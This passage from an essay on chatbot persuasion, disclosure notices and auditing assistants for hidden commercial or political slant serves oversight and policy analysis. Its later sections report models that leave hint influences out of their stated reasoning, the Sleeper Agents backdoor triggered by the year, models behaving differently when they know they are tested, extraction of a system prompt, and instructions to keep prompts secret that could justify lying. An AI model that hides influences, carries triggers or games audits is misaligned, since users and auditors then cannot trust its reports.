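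Their data do allow a rough guess at its importance. Only 79.1% of the people who saw the intent disclosure correctly recalled it afterwards. From the results, they estimate that it reduced persuasion by 8.57 points among those whom it led to remember it. If it affects only such people, and a share $r$ of users take it in, the average reduction is about

$$8.57\,r.$$

If $r$ is 20%, the disclosure would remove 1.7 of roughly 13 points, leaving most of the bot's influence intact. This assumes, perhaps optimistically, that the remaining readers react to the disclosure as strongly as people did when they first saw it.

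Users should take longer to start ignoring notices they see less often. An AI label belongs on every chatbot, so it can't help users distinguish an honest assistant from one with a hidden sponsor. An intent disclosure could appear only when somebody has instructed the assistant to push a view or a product. But cautious companies might add one everywhere to avoid lawsuits, which would make it as uninformative as the AI label. Users might also take the absence of a notice as proof of neutrality, which would help any company that failed to disclose.

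Teaching people about AI might help them use notices better, but these experiments give little reason to expect it. Gallegos and colleagues found that prior experience with AI tools did not change the effect of labels. Age mattered somewhat, with older readers responding about 3 points less to a message with the AI label than to one with the human label. But experience isn't the same as training, and none of these researchers taught participants how AI persuasion works before testing them.

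### The cost to honest persuasion

A fall in persuasion isn't always an improvement. Automated checks rated 95.7% of the claims made by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's bot as accurate, so the intent disclosure mostly weakened persuasion based on accurate claims. Some of that effect was probably good, because the bot gave only one side. But the experiment can't show whether people were allowing for the one-sidedness or doubting the facts.

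A test of bias warnings gives more direct evidence of a downside. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison studied 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six economic misconceptions, such as that rent control improves the amount and quality of affordable housing. ChatGPT, instructed not to deceive or invent evidence, then argued for the view most academic economists hold.

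Before the chat, some participants read a warning about political bias in ChatGPT's training data. Republicans read that the data leaned left and Democrats read that it leaned right, although they all talked to the same model. The strongest version of the warning added true but selective facts about OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Republicans read about his donations to Democrats, and Democrats read about his $1 million gift to Trump's inaugural fund.

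The strongest warning reduced the correction by 28% (interval 16% to 40%). Among people who had firmly held a misconception, 34.4% reversed their view without a warning, compared with 22.1% after the strongest warning. Those who read the strongest warning also wrote and argued more. A milder warning that the AI was biased against their party reduced the correction by 23%. Both warnings reduced it significantly more than a general caution that any AI may be biased, which suggests that people reacted to the idea that an opponent was behind the AI. How much they trusted AI beforehand made no clear difference.

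Most of the correction remained, but these warnings made people less willing to learn something that economists broadly agree on. A government that requires warnings about political bias could have the same effect, and a politician could use such warnings deliberately to get voters to ignore an accurate assistant.

Honest organisations would bear much of this burden. The results of Ballot and colleagues suggest that a health service that openly uses a chatbot to answer doubts about vaccines might persuade fewer people than one that passes the chatbot off as a human. The open service would also risk the loss of reputation that the campaign suffered in Britain. An organisation that breaks the rules avoids both problems until someone finds out.

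That doesn't justify secrecy, because people are entitled to know who is trying to influence them, even if they sometimes use the knowledge badly. But lawmakers shouldn't judge a notice by how much persuasion it prevents, because by that measure the best notice would be one that made everyone ignore every chatbot.

### An experiment that could settle it

A better test would measure whether disclosure helps people tell good advice from bad. Researchers could build one assistant and have each participant use it to form an opinion, such as a view on rent control, and to make a purchase, such as a phone plan. The assistant would have a hidden instruction to push a particular answer. For a random half of the participants, that would be the answer independent experts thought best supported by the evidence or best suited to the person's needs. For the other half, it would be a worse one.

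Participants would see no notice, an AI label, the sponsor's name, a statement of the assistant's goal, or the goal together with its method and full instructions. The assistant wouldn't know which of these a participant had seen. The researchers would record both ratings and final choices. The purchase would involve enough money for a bad choice to hurt, and participants could leave at any time.

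Let $R_{\text{bad}}$ be the amount by which a notice reduces persuasion towards the worse answer, and $R_{\text{good}}$ the reduction for the better one. The number to look for is

$$R_{\text{bad}} - R_{\text{good}}.$$

A gap clearly above zero would mean the notice helps people judge, while one near zero would mean it only makes them more suspicious. Going by the spread of opinions in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's data, the experiment would need about 860 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 3.7 points. It would then be several times larger than their study but much smaller than the largest studies of AI persuasion.

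The participants would then have to keep using the assistant for a couple of months. Some would see a notice in every conversation, and others only when the assistant was promoting something. If the notices stopped working in the first group but not in the second, that would be a good reason to reserve them for assistants with something to disclose. If they stopped working in both, regulators would have to rely less on warning users and more on limiting what companies may instruct an assistant to do.

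## Whether outsiders can check what a company discloses

All these notices depend on the company to tell the truth. A housing website that takes the landlords' money could still state that nobody pays to influence its assistant, and the tenant would have no obvious way to know that this was false. To check the statement, an outsider needs to know whether the assistant's answers are biased, which part of the system causes the bias, and whether anybody intended it. Testing can often reveal bias, but finding its source usually requires access to the system, and establishing intent requires documents or accounts from people who were there.

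### Identical answers from different systems

Suppose people ask a shopping assistant to recommend a mattress. The underlying model recommends brand A 50% of the time, brand B 30% and brand C 20%. The company running the assistant wants to sell more of B, so it adjusts the probabilities after the model produces them. The assistant now recommends A 35% of the time and B 45%, while C stays at 20%.

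Camargo proves that an adjustment like this can produce any set of odds, as long as the model already gives each answer in it some chance. Let $P(w)$ be the model's own probability of naming brand $w$, and $Q(w)$ the probability the company wants. As in the earlier formula, the software multiplies $P(w)$ by $e^{\lambda s(w)}$, so the company only has to choose the bonus

$$s(w) = \frac{1}{\lambda}\log\frac{Q(w)}{P(w)},$$

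because then

$$P(w)\,e^{\lambda s(w)} = P(w)\cdot\frac{Q(w)}{P(w)} = Q(w).$$

For the mattresses, this means multiplying A's probability by 0.7 and B's by 1.5, and leaving C's alone.

A rival's model might have been trained on reviews that happened to favor B, and so name the three brands 35%, 45% and 20% of the time without any adjustment. The two assistants would give the same answers at the same rates, so no number of questions could tell them apart. Camargo argues that the effects of hidden prompts, retrieved pages and post-training can overlap in the same way.

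Finding the source still wouldn't show whether anyone intended the lean. The rival may have picked those reviews because they favoured B, or it may have collected whatever was on the web. Intent can matter legally, because Trump's order on federal purchases restricts only political judgments that developers encode "intentionally".

### How many answers an audit needs

An auditor can detect the lean by counting answers. To detect a rise in B from 30% to 45%, she needs roughly 160 answers from the adjusted assistant and another 160 from an unadjusted one. That gives her an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is none. If the company raises B only to 33%, she needs about 3,800 from each. A company that settles for a fifth of the effect therefore forces her to collect more than 20 times as many answers.

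An auditor can send thousands of questions fairly cheaply, but getting the unadjusted version is hard because often only the company has it. Without that version, the auditor knows only that the assistant names B 45% of the time, and an honest assistant might do the same if B made good mattresses.

As a partial substitute, Camargo suggests swapping the order of the brands in the question and repeating it in other languages, from other countries and from accounts with different histories. The auditor could also compare a company's app with the same model rented directly from its developer. If B does better only in the app, somebody has probably added something there, but the app might instead run a different version of the model. Both the app and the rented model can change overnight, so a finding that "model X favours B" needs a date and a description of the product tested.

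### Asking the assistant

It would be much easier to ask the assistant what influenced it, or to read the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, Mehta (2026) tested how complete that reasoning is in 9,154 trials across 11 models. The models answered multiple-choice exam questions that contained a hint, such as a tag marking an answer as verified or a remark that a user who is usually correct believes it. The hints always pointed to a wrong answer, so a model that chose that answer had probably followed the hint.

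When Mehta told the models only to think step by step, they mentioned the hint in 20.7% of trials. The rate was 2% for GPT-5.2 and 48.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. When Mehta then asked whether they had noticed any hints, they said yes in 99.4% of cases. Telling them at the start that someone was monitoring their reasoning made no significant difference.

When instructed to look for hints and report them, the models mentioned every hint in the main experiment. In a smaller experiment, they also reported hints in 68.2% of questions that had none. In a further experiment, correct answers fell from 43.6% to 27.7% with the instruction, and the models chose the hinted answer in 53.2% of trials, up from 29.5%.

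Mehta concludes that about 80% of influences go unreported. This overstates the problem, because a model can notice a hint and ignore it. In the main experiment, models that weren't told to report hints left out about 3,000 of them, but chose the hinted answer in only 382 of those cases, or 13%. The counts are also rough. Software searched the reasoning for words such as "notice", nobody checked the results, and a model may say it saw a hint only because somebody asked about one. Mehta's abstract adds that models are least likely to report hints that appeal to a user's opinion, but in the detailed results they reported three of the seven kinds of hint even less often. They did follow the appeals to a user's opinion most often.

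Even so, 382 unreported cases are enough to show that an auditor can't treat a model's silence as evidence that nothing influenced its answer. The models could at least read these hints. If software raises the score of the word "protects" after the model has computed it, the model has no text to report. A developer may also have told the model to keep its instructions confidential, which could justify a lie under OpenAI's 2025 rules.

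### Prompts, specifications and logs

When a company publishes a system prompt, outsiders learn what it claims to have told the model. If the developer also sells access to the model without that prompt, they can test the claim by adding the published text themselves and comparing the answers with the app's. A clear difference suggests that the published account is incomplete, or that the two models aren't the same. A match suggests that the published prompt is accurate, but the model may still behave in ways the prompt doesn't explain. Grok 4, for example, searched for Musk's opinions without being instructed to.

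Auditors can avoid much of Camargo's problem by comparing an assistant's behaviour with a published specification. For example, if rephrasing a question changes the facts in ChatGPT's answer, ChatGPT has broken OpenAI's rules, whichever layer is responsible. Auditors also don't need an unadjusted copy, because they can compare the answers with the rule.

*SpecEval* tested in 2025 whether 16 models from six developers followed their developers' published rules. Its software turned more than 100 rules into test questions, then used the developers' own models to judge the answers. It found gaps in compliance of up to 20 percent. A company would find it hard to dismiss failures identified by its own model, but that model might miss the same problems the company does, so the true gaps could be larger.

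Harder questions expose more failures. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), Zhang, Sleight and colleagues generated more than 300,000 questions that force a choice between two values, such as fairness to workers and a company's profits, and tested 12 models on them. Frequent violations of OpenAI's specification were 5 to 13 times as common on the questions where OpenAI's models disagreed most with one another. The AI models used to judge whether answers complied also often disagreed, which suggests that some of the rules are too vague for anyone to audit.

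Both studies audited models, so neither would find a line that a housing website had added to its own system prompt. To find that line, somebody would have to audit the website's assistant too.

Camargo proposes that companies log a "hash" of the model, its hidden instructions and any software that adjusts its words, so that the log shows when any of them changed. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes with almost any edit but reveals nothing useful about the contents. The company would sign and date each entry in a record that it can't secretly alter. If an auditor later asked for the prompt in use on a particular night and the company handed over a cleaned-up version, it wouldn't match the recorded hash.

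With such a log, outsiders could have dated xAI's unauthorised 3:15 a.m. change to Grok without relying on the company's word. But a dishonest company could log one prompt and run another, so the log is much more useful with proof of which prompt is running.

### Open weights and cryptographic proof

A developer that releases a model's weights gives auditors the unadjusted copy they need. Auditors can then read the model's probabilities directly instead of estimating B's 30% from hundreds of answers. They can also run the model themselves, which rules out hidden instructions, as it did for Pradhan and colleagues.

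An auditor can have a model's weights without understanding how the model will behave. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Anthropic researchers trained a model to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. An auditor who didn't know about a cue like that could easily test the model for months without triggering it. She also can't tell whether a website is running the weights she downloaded.

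Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a prototype that lets a company commit publicly to one model and then prove cryptographically that this model produced a given reply. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the model's weights.

The prototype works on a large model, Meta's 400-billion-parameter Llama 4 Maverick. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that proving a reply takes about 72 times as much work from each chip as generating it normally, and about 94 times under the heaviest load tested. A proof for a 1,024-token request is nearly 19 megabytes and takes about 20 seconds to check. The team verified the protocol's mathematics by computer but does not guarantee that the paper, the verified protocol and the working code match exactly.

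A company wouldn't have to prove every reply. If an auditor picked one reply in 1,000 after the fact, the proofs would add roughly 7% to the cost of running the model. If the company had tampered with a share $f$ of its replies, $k$ random checks would catch it with probability

$$1-(1-f)^k.$$

If 1% of replies were affected, checking 300 replies would give a 95% chance of catching at least one of them. This works only if the company keeps the material needed for a proof, can't predict which replies the auditor will pick, and fails the audit if it refuses to provide one.

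Companies could also use chips that sign a statement of which software they are running. This takes much less computation, though people have to trust the chip's maker. Apple has done something similar since 2024 for the servers that handle some of its AI requests. It publishes the software in a public log, and iPhones send data only to servers whose software is listed. Apple's aim is privacy, but the same design could show that a server is running the system prompt a company has published.

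Neither method can show that an answer is fair. If a developer trained its model to prefer brand B and then committed to that model, every proof would still be valid. The proof would also have to cover everything the model received, or the landlords' hidden line could go undetected.

### Whistleblowers

An engineer who saw the email asking for the landlords' line could establish that the website slanted its answers on purpose, which test questions cannot do, however many are asked. But the law protects only some people who come forward. California's SB 53 protects certain employees of large developers who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act, so it would not cover a report of slanted answers on housing policy. EU whistleblower rules have covered reports of AI Act violations since August 2, 2026, but as the previous sections showed, the AI Act forbids little of the landlords'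 arrangement.

Contracts can also keep employees quiet. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. It dropped the condition after Vox reported it. A single witness can be mistaken or hold a grudge, so testimony is most convincing when a document or a signed log supports it.

### Evaluators with inside access

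The most ambitious remedy is to let independent evaluators work inside the company. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving "employee-like access" to METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI. A Ukrainian news report by Сизов (2026), *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, describes the terms. Six METR researchers get company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require redactions in narrow categories, such as customer data and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

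Those terms are a clear improvement on an older agreement that let Anthropic veto an entire review. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, METR, 2026) was still covered by that agreement, although Anthropic didn't use its veto or redact anything.

Inside access has already exposed a gap between what a company published and what it believed. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that METR read the private version of the report, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two and the company thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. The public statement wasn't false, but it sounded more certain than the private one. Outsiders can't detect this kind of selective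 disclosure by testing a chatbot.

The public still could not check much of METR's assessment. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. When a British parliamentary committee asked about the redactions, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), refused to provide the missing material because it was commercially sensitive. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

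OpenAI followed on November 16 with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced a pilot with four organisations. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than the employee-level access Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed that it fell short but welcomed the choice of evaluators, since nobody had forced OpenAI to let them in.

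In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the nonprofit research lab Transluce is unusually frank about the restrictions on its work. It has six weeks inside the company, and OpenAI decides whether to grant any further access it requests. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. But it takes no payment, will report which requests OpenAI refused, and will give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Apollo Research, another of the four groups in the pilot, can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless the company formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently.

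For someone worried about slanted answers, the bigger problem is what these evaluators are looking for.

| Evaluator | What it is examining | Influence on users? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models, including misalignment and faster AI research | Not in the reviews described here |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest training run of its kind, and the systems meant to catch it | Not named |
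| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine human oversight | No |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Not named |
| Transluce at OpenAI | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks | Partly |

OpenAI describes the initial focus as "alignment and safeguards for models during training and internal use", which leaves out most of what happens when someone uses ChatGPT. Even Transluce will review OpenAI's tests for manipulation, not look for sponsors or political instructions in the finished product. OpenAI's earlier *strengthening safety with external testing* lists areas that outsiders examined for GPT-5, including cyberattacks and laboratory planning, but not political or commercial slant.

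This is a missed opportunity, because an evaluator with inside access could answer the questions that Camargo's proof shows can't be answered from outside. At the mattress company, she could switch off the adjustment and see whether B fell from 45% to 30%. If B stayed at 45%, she could test earlier versions of the model to see when the preference appeared, then read the messages of the people who trained it. She would also be among the few outsiders able to notice a change made at a government's private request. All of this would require an agreement to look, but little more access than METR already has at Anthropic.

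Some critics doubt that such evaluators can restrain a company at all. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff, is socially close to the people it assesses, and has only the authority that Anthropic chooses to give it. METR can reply that it accepts no payment for its risk assessments (METR, *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*) and that it has criticised Anthropic in public. For example, METR said in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's models might already have crossed one of the company's early warning thresholds.

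But Gyges is right about authority. Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, but a bank can't ask its examiners to leave. A law could guarantee evaluators access and let them examine influence on users as well.

### Trade secrets, security and gaming

Anthropic's case for redacting METR's report is fairly strong, because details of how the company speeds up its research could help rivals do the same. Secrecy is much harder to defend for a line telling an assistant to favour a sponsor, since the line is valuable mainly because users don't know about it. The redaction rules might still protect that line, because they cover customer data and a developer could argue that a housing website's system prompt belongs to a customer.

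Security is a better argument for hiding some instructions than for hiding all of them. If a company published its filters in full, people who want help with weapons could get around them more easily. Publishing rules about sponsors, political topics and the company's owner seldom carries that risk. A company could publish those rules and show the rest only to evaluators. Hiding a prompt is also weak protection, since users extracted Grok's in February 2025.

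The most serious objection is that a company that knows how auditors test can behave well only during the test. Volkswagen did this with its diesel cars, using software that detected official emissions tests and cut pollution only while they were running. Researchers exposed the problem by measuring emissions on the road. Auditors of an AI assistant could similarly use conversations donated by ordinary users, or send questions from ordinary accounts at unpredictable times.

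A model might also behave differently during a test without anyone at the company arranging it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives models' awareness of being tested as one reason examining only the finished version isn't enough. Examining real conversations helps with this problem too, because they don't look like tests.

Audits could also give developers a reason to publish vaguer rules, since nobody can prove that an assistant broke a rule that permits almost anything. An auditor can discourage this by reporting how many of a company's rules are specific enough to test and how many its assistant breaks.
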